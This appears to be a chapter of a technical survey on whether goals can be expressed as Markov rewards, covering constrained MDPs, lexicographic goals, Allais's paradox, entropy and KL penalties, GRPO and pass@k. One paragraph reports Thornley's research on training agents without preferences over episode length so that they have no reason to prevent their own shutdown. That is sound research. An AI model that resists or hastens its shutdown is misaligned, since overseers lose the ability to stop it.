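### Constraints on expected totals

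In a constrained MDP, the agent maximizes the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others at or above given thresholds. Suppose a delivery firm wants the highest expected income, provided that its expected noise balance (quiet credits minus noise) is at least 0. It has three plans, with expected income and balance $X = (10, -1)$, $Y = (1, 0)$ and $Z = (0, 1)$. The firm prefers $Y$ to $X$ because $X$ violates the noise constraint. An even chance of $X$ or $Z$ gives $(5, 0)$, and an even chance of $Y$ or $Z$ gives $(0.5, 0.5)$. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the firm prefers the one with $X$, which has the higher expected income. Mixing each plan equally with $Z$ has reversed the preference, which violates independence.

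The firm's preferences also violate continuity. The firm ranks $Y$ above $Z$ and $Z$ above $X$, but no mixture of $Y$ and $X$ is exactly as good as $Z$. $Y$ alone is better than $Z$, and adding even a small chance of $X$ makes the expected balance negative and the mixture worse than $Z$. Bowling and colleagues also report that constraints break both axioms, although their printed example for continuity mixes the middle lottery with the worst one instead of the best with the worst.

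Memory does not help, because the threshold applies to an average over histories, not to any single history. One such constraint is an upper limit on a foraging animal's probability of death.

Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, used constrained MDPs to question Sutton's claim. In one example, an agent on the left can stay or move right, an agent on the right can only stay, and only the first step counts. Each action earns a main reward and a constrained reward, and the expected constrained reward must be at least 0. Staying on the left earns 0 in both, staying on the right earns 1 in both, and moving earns 1 in the main reward but −1 in the constrained one. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, always moving gives an expected constrained reward of −0.6, which violates the constraint, and never moving gives an expected main reward of only 0.2.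 Moving with probability 0.25 exactly satisfies the constraint and raises the expected main reward to 0.4. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.6, it should move with probability 2/3 instead. The best policy here is random and depends on the starting distribution, whereas an ordinary finite discounted MDP always has a deterministic policy that is optimal however the agent starts.

Adding $\lambda$ times the constrained reward to the main one does not single out the right policy for any value of $\lambda$. With the combined reward, moving earns $1 - \lambda$ and staying on the left earns 0, so the agent should always move if $\lambda$ is below 1 and never move if it is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy is optimal, including the forbidden ones.

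Szepesvári concludes that the reward hypothesis is limiting for problems with such constraints, but he still recommends ordinary reinforcement-learning methods as a component. An algorithm can adjust $\lambda$ quickly and the policy slowly. Most published methods of this kind did the opposite, which made the policy swing between the extremes in his simulation.

*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative result to goals that are convex functions of how often the agent takes each action in each state. These include constrained problems and some forms of imitation learning. No fixed Markov reward expresses these goals in general, but the paper recasts the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other keeps changing the reward. "Enough" in the title therefore means that reward-maximizing algorithms can solve these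 problems, whereas Sutton's hypothesis requires a single reward that expresses the goal.

### Several rewards and Harsanyi's theorem

Income and noise are two rewards that the designer wants to trade off. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, ask when a goal defined by several expected returns has the same policy ordering as a single Markov reward on the same states, with the same discount. They prove that this is possible only if the single reward can be a weighted sum,

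$$R(s,a) = w_1 R_1(s,a) + \dots + w_k R_k(s,a).$$

The theorem resembles a result about groups that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If the preferences of the group and of each member fit expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate needed a separate proof because an MDP can have infinitely many trajectories, and its policies can produce only some of the lotteries over those trajectories.

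Their theorem excludes the max-min goal, which ranks policies by their smallest expected return across several rewards, unless the same reward always gives the smallest return. Suppose one policy gives two customers expected benefits of 4 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 4. Both policies have a minimum of 0, but choosing between them by coin toss gives each customer an expected benefit of 2, so the goal ranks the mixture above both. This violates the independence axiom, so adding memory to the states cannot make the goal expressible as a reward. The theorem alone would not show this, because it keeps the states fixed.

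Skalse and Abate suggest an intuition for the result, that the best choice may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already received. That intuition fits a different goal, maximizing the average of the smaller actual total. Suppose the agent twice gives one unit to one of two customers. Tossing a coin each time gives both customers an expected total of 1, which is the best possible minimum and requires no memory. But half the time, one customer gets both units, so the smaller actual total averages 0.5, while alternating between customers guarantees 1. This second goal assigns a utility to every history, so a record of the first choice is enough to make its reward Markov.

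### Strict priorities

A lexicographic goal, such as "safety first, then income", ranks policies by one expected return and uses a second only to break ties. It violates continuity for the same reason as the preferences of the dispatcher who would accept any number of late parcels to avoid the smallest chance of a lost one.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive such goals from axioms. They start from a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, which shows that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, have a utility made of several numbers that we compare lexicographically. They then add memorylessness, with an exception for events after which nothing matters, so that it also covers zero discounts. The utility of an event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$ becomes

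$$u(e \cdot \tau) = r(e) + \Gamma(e)\,u(\tau),$$

where $r(e)$ is a list of rewards and $\Gamma(e)$ a matrix that replaces the discount. In this matrix, a number with high priority may affect those below it but not those above.

Hausner's theorem does not determine how many numbers each utility needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough if continuity holds among safe outcomes and there is a single kind of unsafe outcome, any chance of which makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. A safe outcome has the utility $(0, v)$, where $v$ is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has the utility $(-1, 0)$.

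Suppose rewards are not discounted, and a robot earns 5 and then enters a stretch with a 10% chance of disaster, earning 10 if there is no disaster. The stretch alone has a utility of $(-0.1, 9)$. With the earlier 5 it becomes $(-0.1, 13.5)$, because the 5 counts only in the 90% of cases without a disaster. A plan that earns nothing but has a 9% chance of disaster has a utility of $(-0.09, 0)$, which is better because disaster is less likely.

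Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic goals, unlike constrained goals, have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. They attribute the difference to independence, which lexicographic goals satisfy. Their proof assumes that every multiplier on the diagonal of $\Gamma$ is below 1. In the safety example, the multiplier for the chance of disaster is exactly 1, so the theorem does not directly cover that goal in tasks without a time limit.

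In practice, almost every action changes the risk a little, so income would rarely affect the decision. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals without any trade-off may be uncommon, and that a single reward may be enough in a known environment. For example, if any two policies either have the same risk or differ in risk by at least 0.01, and their expected incomes differ by at most 100, a penalty of more than 10,000 for a disaster ranks them correctly. The penalty fails once randomized policies allow smaller differences in risk.

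Ignoring small differences in risk can violate transitivity. Suppose three plans have risks of 1%, 1.5% and 2% and incomes of 1, 2 and 3. A designer who puts lower risk first, but chooses by income when risks differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, prefers the second plan to the first and the third to the second, but the first to the third.

### Incomparable goals

The goal in the example of the walk on the beach and the breakfast breaks completeness. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's for incomplete preferences. Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and hard to accept even as an ideal. He later reported in a correction (Aumann, 1964) that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated, but holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if a continuity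 assumption is strengthened.

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok) represents incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. One lottery is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. In reinforcement learning, the designer could specify several rewards. If three policies have expected returns of $(3, 1)$, $(1, 3)$ and $(1.5, 3.5)$ under two rewards, the third policy is better than the second under both rewards, but the first is not comparable with either. No single reward can reproduce this pattern, because it would have to rank the first policy above or below at least one of the others, or tie it with both, which would make the second and third tie as well.

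The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incompleteness. An agent with no preference between histories of different lengths would have no reason to prevent or hasten its own shutdown. In small grid worlds, Thornley and co-workers let an agent play the same task repeatedly and reduced its reward for lengths it had already chosen often. The agent learned to choose between lengths at random while still collecting rewards efficiently at each length. Random choice alone does not distinguish a missing preference from indifference. If one option were slightly improved, an indifferent agent would choose it every time, whereas an agent with no preference could still choose either. The training reward ranks every policy over the whole series of rounds, so the missing preference can only be a feature of the agent's choices within a round.

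### Transformed returns and modal goals

Skalse and Abate prove in their second theorem that if two Markov rewards with the same constant discount of at least 0.5 rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other. A designer who wants to make an agent risk-averse by changing its reward therefore cannot find a Markov reward whose return is the square root or logarithm of the original return.

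Ties between histories show why. With a discount of 0.5, earning 2 at the first step and nothing afterwards has a return of 2, and so does earning 1 at every step. If we replace the rewards 0, 1 and 2 with $a$, $b$ and $c$, the returns become $c + a$ and $2b$, so they stay equal only if $b$ is halfway between $a$ and $c$. Taking the square root of each reward gives 0, 1 and 1.41, which breaks the tie.

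Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on the discount is necessary, though some condition on the discount is needed. With a discount of 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the first step where two histories differ always determines which has the higher return, because all later steps together can change the difference by at most about 0.22. Raising the middle reward to 1.1 leaves the order of all histories unchanged, but it is not an affine transformation of the rewards.

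This theorem is more limited than the failures of independence, because concave utilities of the return satisfy the vNM axioms. Augmenting the state or varying the discount can give them a Markov reward, as with the square root and the exponential utility. The theorem rules out only a Markov reward that keeps both the states and the discount fixed.

Modal goals, which concern what the agent *could* do, fail for another reason. Skalse and Abate's main example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Suppose a robot enters a yard through a gate and stays there. It has satisfied the instruction if the gate also opens from the inside and violated it otherwise, but its observations and actions may be identical in both cases. The goal therefore breaks Bowling and colleagues' Assumption 1, under which a goal is a preference relation over histories, rather than any axiom about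 lotteries.

A longer memory would not help the robot, because the missing fact never appeared in its history, but a plan of the gate would. Skalse and Abate prove that every modal goal has an equivalent ordinary reward in any one known environment, but that no single reward works in all environments unless the goal never really depended on what was possible. They consider the first part unsatisfactory because the designer would have to list every state from which the robot can return, and reinforcement learning is supposed to work in unknown environments. They also see a practical use for modal goals. An agent trained to avoid states close to an unsafe state, and not just the unsafe state itself, has a margin of error if its simulator underestimates some dangers.

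### What greater expressive power costs

A designer with such a goal can use a more expressive notation than Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 notations in pairs. One notation is at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can reproduce every policy ordering that the other can. The comparison covers only policies, deterministic or random, that depend on the current state alone.

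| Notation | An ordering it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Markov rewards, reward machines | one where a tiny change to a policy makes its value jump |
| long-run average reward | one that depends on the first steps of an endless task |
| probability that a logical formula about the history holds | a strict ranking of three policies when nothing is random |
| expected value of any function of the history | reaching a goal with at least 50% probability, where more is no better |
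| any function of several expected returns | strict priorities |
| direct ranking of all policies | none |

The logical formulas in the third row are statements such as "eventually reach the goal". When nothing is random, each policy makes a formula either true or false, so only two scores are possible. The fourth row covers every goal that satisfies the vNM axioms for histories, however much memory its reward would need.

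More expressive notations can be harder to specify and optimize. A direct ranking of policies can express any ordering of them, but the designer has to write it out. To express every ordering that a function of expected returns allows, the designer may need a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, which is 40,000 rewards for 100 states and four actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive notations is tractable in general, but they did not measure how hard they are to optimize.

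The difficulty of solving a constrained MDP depends on whether the policy may randomize. Szepesvári notes that a finite constrained MDP can be written as a linear program, so finding the best policy can be practical if randomness is acceptable. It may not be acceptable for a website or a self-driving car, because users expect explainable, repeatable decisions. Even deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard. The proof uses a map of $N$ cities and gives the agent a reward of 1 each time it leaves its home city. Constraints can force the discounted total to equal what the agent would earn by coming home every $N$ steps. A deterministic policy can achieve this only by visiting every city once per tour, and finding such a tour is known to be NP-hard.

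For goals that are smooth functions of several expected returns, Skalse and Abate suggest adjusting the policy's parameters in the direction that improves the function's value. This doesn't require a single reward, but the designer must still know the function. Most methods that learn a reward from people's judgements assume that the reward is Markov, so they would misrepresent people whose goals are not Markov.

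### Allais's choices

Subramani and colleagues also ask whether these goals are reasonable, because a designer who accepts independence and continuity has little reason to go beyond functions of the history. Mean minus variance is hard to defend because it ranks a free ticket with a 25% chance of winning 2 below no ticket. The ticket has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.75, so it scores −0.25, while no ticket scores 0. A designer who wants reliability can instead use an increasing concave utility, which never rejects a free chance of a gain.

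The best-known case against independence is a pair of choices Maurice Allais devised in 1953. People first choose between a certain \$1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million. Many people take the certain \$1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of \$5 million in the second. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, \$1 million a utility of 1 and \$5 million a utility of $u$. The first choice implies that $1 > 0.89 + 0.1u$, or $0.11 > 0.1u$. The second implies that $0.1u > 0.11$, so no utility function fits both.

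Leonard Savage made these choices himself but later decided he had been wrong. He pictured the options as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay \$1 million under both options of the first pair and nothing under both options of the second, so they should not affect either choice. Tickets 1 to 11 pay the same amounts in the second pair as in the first, so Savage changed his second answer.

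Allais's defenders reply that the other 89 tickets do matter. Someone who gives up a certain million and gets nothing has lost through their own choice, whereas someone who had an 11% chance would probably have got nothing anyway. A supporter of the axiom can accept this and count "nothing, after refusing a certain million" as a separate outcome with a lower utility. The choices then no longer violate independence. A reward function can make the same distinction if the history records which options the agent refused. But if every difference between situations may count as a different outcome, any choices would satisfy the axiom trivially. A designer who relies on the axiom therefore has to decide in advance which features of a history matter.

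### Changing the plan halfway

Another argument for independence comes from decisions made in several steps. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether the delivery firm gets plan $Z$ or may choose between $X$ and $Y$. Before the toss, the firm should plan to choose $X$, because this gives $(5, 0)$ on average instead of $(0.5, 0.5)$. If it then gets to choose and applies the noise limit afresh, the limit rules out $X$ and the firm takes $Y$. It abandons its own plan, although before the toss it would have given up almost 4.5 of expected income to prevent this. Independence rules out such reversals because it requires a firm that prefers $Y$ to $X$ after the toss to plan on choosing $Y$ before it.

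The economist Mark Machina answered this argument in 1989. The reversal happens only if the decision maker evaluates the remaining choices as though the earlier risks had never existed, and someone who rejects independence has no reason to do that. In Machina's example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright, which is the max-min preference for a mixture. After the toss, the loser points out that she still prefers tossing a coin to choosing a child, and asks for another toss. She can refuse, because the loser has already had a fair chance. The firm can likewise choose $X$ after the toss, because $Z$ would have compensated for the noise.

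Machina's reply works, but it makes the right action depend on events that can no longer happen. This is no problem for an agent that follows a policy chosen in advance, because the calculation happened before it started. But an agent that replans at every step has to know what the other branches contained and how likely they were. Like the agent that maximized the median, it cannot use the usual Bellman equations.

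Running many robots partly resolves the dispute. If 500 robots follow $X$ and 500 follow $Z$, the fleet actually earns 5 per robot with a balanced noise account. The limit then applies to what happens to the fleet, and the firm can have ordinary vNM preferences over the fleet's histories. If one robot makes one trip, the same limit permits an even chance of breaking the noise rule. A designer who finds that unacceptable probably wants a penalty for each breach, which a reward can express.

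### Money pumps

A money-pump argument is meant to show that an agent that violates an axiom will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The designer who ignored small differences in risk would pay a little to exchange the first plan for the second, a little more to exchange the second for the third, and then pay again to return to the first. The usual reply is that an agent that foresees the whole series can refuse the first trade. That protects it from this series, but it still has no most preferred plan among the three.

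The argument for completeness needs three options: a breakfast with coffee, a plain breakfast, and a walk. Someone with no preference between the walk and either breakfast might trade the breakfast with coffee for the walk, then the walk for the plain breakfast, and so give up the coffee for nothing. They can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they gave up earlier. This rule requires memory and makes the choice between the walk and the plain breakfast depend on the past, but it doesn't require them to compare a walk with a breakfast. The argument therefore shows that incomplete preferences need a sensible rule for choosing, not that they are irrational.

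Neither of these money pumps works against an agent with strict priorities, because its preferences are complete and transitive. A seller could still take all the income of an agent that puts safety first by offering one tiny reduction in risk after another. The agent would consider each trade good, so the only objection is that few people have such a goal. Most people will accept a slightly higher risk of death to drive to a better restaurant.

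## Checking what the training procedure maximizes

A designer who has found the right reward still has to check that the training algorithm maximizes its expected total, because many widely used algorithms do not. Some add a term that keeps behaviour varied or close to that of an earlier model, and others give some tasks more weight than the reward does. These changes have practical reasons, but each can change which policy is best.

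### The entropy bonus

Soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Wang and colleagues used for their simulated robots, adds a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. It measures unpredictability by entropy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus, the policy that maximizes expected value plus $\beta H(\pi)$ is the softmax policy, in which $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\beta}$.

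Suppose two actions have values of 1 and 0, and $\beta = 1$. The softmax policy takes the better action with probability 0.731, so its expected value is 0.731. Adding its entropy of 0.582 gives a soft value of 1.313, which is more than the better action is worth by itself. Under the independence axiom, a lottery over the same two outcomes with the same probabilities is worth the weighted average of their values, 0.731, so the soft value conflicts with the axiom.

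The bonus can also change where the agent goes. Suppose one room offers a single action with reward 1 and another offers ten actions with reward 0. With $\beta = 1$, their soft values are 1 and $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so the agent prefers the second room, even though it gives no reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second room's soft value is only 0.23 and the agent chooses the first. Lowering $\beta$ never reduces the expected return of the best soft policy. With $n$ actions per state, that policy falls short of the best possible return by at most $\beta \ln n/(1-\gamma)$. For two actions, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.07.

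### Chance and choice

Pitis derives the softmax policy from axioms in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, where he applies independence to chance in the environment but not to the agent's own choices. His reason is that an agent that chooses for itself can still change its mind, whereas a lottery imposes the outcome. On this view, the entropy bonus is the value of being able to choose. To the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency he adds three conditions:

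- The ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values, and not on what other actions are available. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The probability of an action depends only on how much value the agent would lose if that action were removed.
- Better actions are more probable, and improving an action never lowers the value of having the choice.

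Let $\psi(d)$ be the probability ratio for two actions whose values differ by $d$. With three actions, the ratio of the first to the third is the product of the other two ratios, so $\psi(d_1 + d_2) = \psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)$. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which give the softmax policy. The second condition then determines the bonus, because removing an action of probability $p$ has to cost $-\beta\log(1-p)$. In the example, removing the worthless action costs $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$, which takes the soft value from 1.313 to 1. Over many steps, we get the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman optimality equation with a smooth version:

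$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

(Pitis writes $1/\beta$ for the weight that we call $\beta$.)

The theorem is correct, but some of its assumptions are strong. Pitis acknowledges this about the second condition, which is mainly responsible for the entropy term. He also assumes that choosing is valuable. That is plausible for an agent that is still learning, but if the agent knows all the values and nothing will change, it is hard to see why a choice between ten worthless actions should be worth anything. The third condition requires the agent to take the second-worst action more often than the worst, although an agent that maximizes expected return would take neither. Without this requirement, the ordinary Bellman equation would also satisfy the second condition, except where actions tie.

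The independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when some options are nearly the same. If a language model has eleven equally good responses and ten of them are paraphrases of one another, the softmax policy gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability together. The proof also requires at least three actions. The axioms do not determine $\beta$, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so we can interpret its value only if we know the scale of the rewards.

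Discounts above 1, which Pitis's earlier axioms allow, cause another difficulty. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, and a risky one has a reward of −25 and a discount of 2. The best policy always takes the safe action and has a value of 20. But a softmax policy sometimes takes the risky action too, and if $\beta$ is above about 2.6, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution. Pitis's axiom of horizon continuity excludes such cases.

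### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually starts from a trained language model, the reference model $\pi_0$, and penalizes the new model for moving away from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as the new one favours responses that the reference model rarely gives. For a given prompt, training maximizes

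$$J(\pi) = E_\pi[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

If the reference model gives all responses the same probability, this is the entropy bonus again, apart from a constant.

A short proof by Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, finds the best policy without calculus. Define a distribution $p^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log Z + \beta\log\big(p^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$. If we put this into $J$, the terms with $\pi_0$ cancel and

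$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical distributions, so $p^*$ is the unique best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier.

With three possible responses, the best policies are:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
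|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

A policy that maximizes expected reward would always give C. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives B more often than C, because the reference model does.

No fixed reward has this objective as its expected return. Suppose two responses both have a reward of 0 and the reference model gives each half the time. A policy that always gives the same response scores $-0.69\beta$, but one that chooses between them by coin toss scores 0. Adding $\beta\log(\pi_0(y)/\pi(y))$ to $r(y)$ makes the penalty part of the reward, but this "reward" depends on the policy it is supposed to evaluate.

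*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that the best policy also depends on the order of the two models in the penalty. With the reversed penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, setting the derivative to zero gives $\pi(y) = \beta\,\pi_0(y)/(c - r(y))$, where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a right and a wrong response start out equally likely, with rewards of 1 and 0 and $\beta = 0.1$, the wrong response ends up with a probability of about 0.005% under the usual penalty and 4.8% under the reversed one.

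### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for $p^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the likelihood of some evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) develops this reading. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two texts, which are inoffensive with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, and the reward for each text is the logarithm of its probability of being inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes the first text with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities after we learn that the text was inoffensive. With $\beta = 0.5$, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, as if we had received the same evidence twice.

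Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for adjusting language models. They argue that maximizing reward without the penalty makes a model repeat a few high-scoring texts, whereas methods that match a target distribution without maximizing a reward work well. The equivalence is exact, so the trained model's behaviour can't show which of the two descriptions is correct. But the Bayesian description explains why a designer might want a spread of responses, while maximizing reward gives no reason to produce one unless several responses tie for the highest reward. The Bayesian description is literally true only if the reward is a log-likelihood. A reward fitted to comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model need not be one, and calling it evidence is then a modelling choice. Korbak and colleagues admit that their view offers little help in choosing $\beta$.

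For right-or-wrong rewards, we can at least translate $\beta$ into something concrete. If the reference model is right with probability $p_0$, the best policy is right with probability

$$\frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}.$$

Dymetman calculates that a success rate of 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. A training run usually uses a single $\beta$ for prompts of very different difficulty. With a $\beta$ of 0.23, the target success rate is only about 7% for a prompt that the reference model gets right once in a thousand tries.

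As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model's distribution with the wrong answers filtered out. At exactly zero, every policy that is always right ties for best, including one that always gives the same right answer. A very small $\beta$ can lead to nearly the same repetition, because a real model may be unable to represent the filtered distribution. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three symbols, which count as right if the first symbol equals the last. The model chose each symbol based only on the one before, so it could not compare the last with the first. With $\beta = 0.1$, it put 97% of the probability on a single sequence. Other policies that the model could represent were much closer to the filtered distribution, but the closest by one measure was right only 39% of the time. The collapse therefore resulted from the weight that a small $\beta$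 puts on success, not from a failure to maximize the objective.

The penalty may also matter less than its formula suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training at a given KL divergence. When this is true, the stopping point is as much a design choice as the value of $\beta$.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

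Many language models now train on mathematics or programming problems where a program can check each answer. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $M$ responses to each prompt and gives each response a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones, and each update raises or lowers a response's log-probability in proportion to it.

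Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly. Without the division, the average update follows the slope of $p$, apart from a constant factor. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show what the division changes. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so in a large group the average update is

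$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the prompts instead of the average success rate. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 0.251 to its term in this average, about three times the 0.080 added by raising it from 0.50 to 0.54, although both are gains of four percentage points. Raising one prompt from 0.01 to 0.05 even increases the arcsine objective more than raising another from 0.50 to 0.60, although the second change increases expected reward more.

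Again, no reward can reproduce the resulting policy ordering. Suppose one policy solves two prompts with probabilities 0.5 and 0, and another solves them with probabilities 0 and 0.5. Mixing the policies equally gives 0.25 for both prompts. All three have the same expected reward, but the arcsine objective averaged over the two prompts is 0.79 for each original policy and 1.05 for the mixture.

The factor of three holds only for large groups. Davis and Recht also give an exact formula for any group size. Under that formula, the rise from 0.01 to 0.05 counts only about 1.4 times as much as the rise from 0.50 to 0.54 when $M = 8$, and the objective is $p$ when $M = 2$. Small groups weaken the effect because most of them contain no right answer when the prompt is very hard, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that programs typically skip such groups. Many implementations also add a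 small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant also moves the objective towards $p$. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that the arcsine does not apply to variants that leave out the division, such as Dr. GRPO.

How much this matters is uncertain. With a single prompt, maximizing an increasing function of $p$ also maximizes $p$. A sufficiently flexible model could reach a success rate of 1 on every prompt, which is the best result under either objective. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any transformation to $p$ itself, and compare the choice to choosing between the hinge loss and the logarithmic loss in classification. But training normally stops long before every prompt is solved, and until then the weights influence which prompts improve. With a KL penalty, the success rate does not go to 1. *Reinforcement Learning with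 Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that under mild conditions it converges to a fixed level above the reference model's.

The division can do more than reweight prompts if a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group, for example through a bonus for differing from them. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives one such case, with groups of four, where the division moved the predicted end point of training from a probability of 0.875 to 0.686. A trained nine-billion-parameter model ended at 0.695.

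### Training for the best of several tries

A programmer who can test every answer may need only one of $k$ answers to be correct. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the probability of getting at least one correct answer, called pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) shows that the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of $p$ multiplied by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is $k$ times the probability that the other $k-1$ answers are all wrong. For $k = 8$, the multiplier is about 7.5 at $p = 0.01$ and 0.06 at $p = 0.5$.

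The next table shows how much the same improvement of four percentage points adds to each of four objectives. REINFORCE is the basic method that weights each response by its reward. Rejection sampling here means training the model on its own correct answers, with equal total weight for every prompt it solves. The scales differ, so values are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Objective for one prompt | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.50 to 0.54 | 0.95 to 0.99 |
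|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 0.251 | 0.080 | 0.251 |
| rejection sampling, many samples | $\log p$ | 1.609 | 0.077 | 0.041 |
| pass@8 | $1-(1-p)^8$ | 0.259 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

For graded rewards, the corresponding objective is max@k, the expected reward of the best of $k$ responses. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with first using reinforcement learning to optimize pass@k, and Walder and Karkhanis with extending the approach to graded rewards. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) uses max@k to match training to a user who samples several responses and keeps the best. This objective favours risk. If the user asks once, a policy that always earns 0.6 beats one that earns 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. If the user asks eight times and keeps the best response,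 the risky policy earns 0.94 on average, while the safe one still earns 0.6. The objective is still an expected utility if we treat the set of $k$ responses as the outcome, so it suits a user who does pick the best one.

Training to maximize pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, can harm a user who asks only once. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that all prompts share the same parameters, so an update that helps one may hurt another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard prompt from 0.01 to 0.02 and lowers it on an easy one from 0.50 to 0.40. Average pass@8 rises from 0.537 to 0.566, while the average success rate on a single try falls from 0.255 to 0.21.

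The opposite problem occurs when training for success on one try does little for users who make many. In one training run reported in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised a small model's success rate on one try from 19.2% to 42.6%, but its rate over 32 tries only from 62.7% to 69.4%. Dymetman cites several studies in which the trained model did worse over many tries than the original model.

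### What developers report using

Developers who publish their methods often use variants of GRPO, and the differences affect the objective. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from Moonshot AI, describes a method that subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the arcsine result does not apply. The method also penalizes the squared logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The old probabilities come from the model that generated the responses, not from a fixed reference.

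A moving reference limits the size of each step rather than the final distance. With an ordinary KL penalty and exact optimization, each round multiplies the probability of a response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so ten rounds have the same effect as one round with $\beta$ divided by ten.

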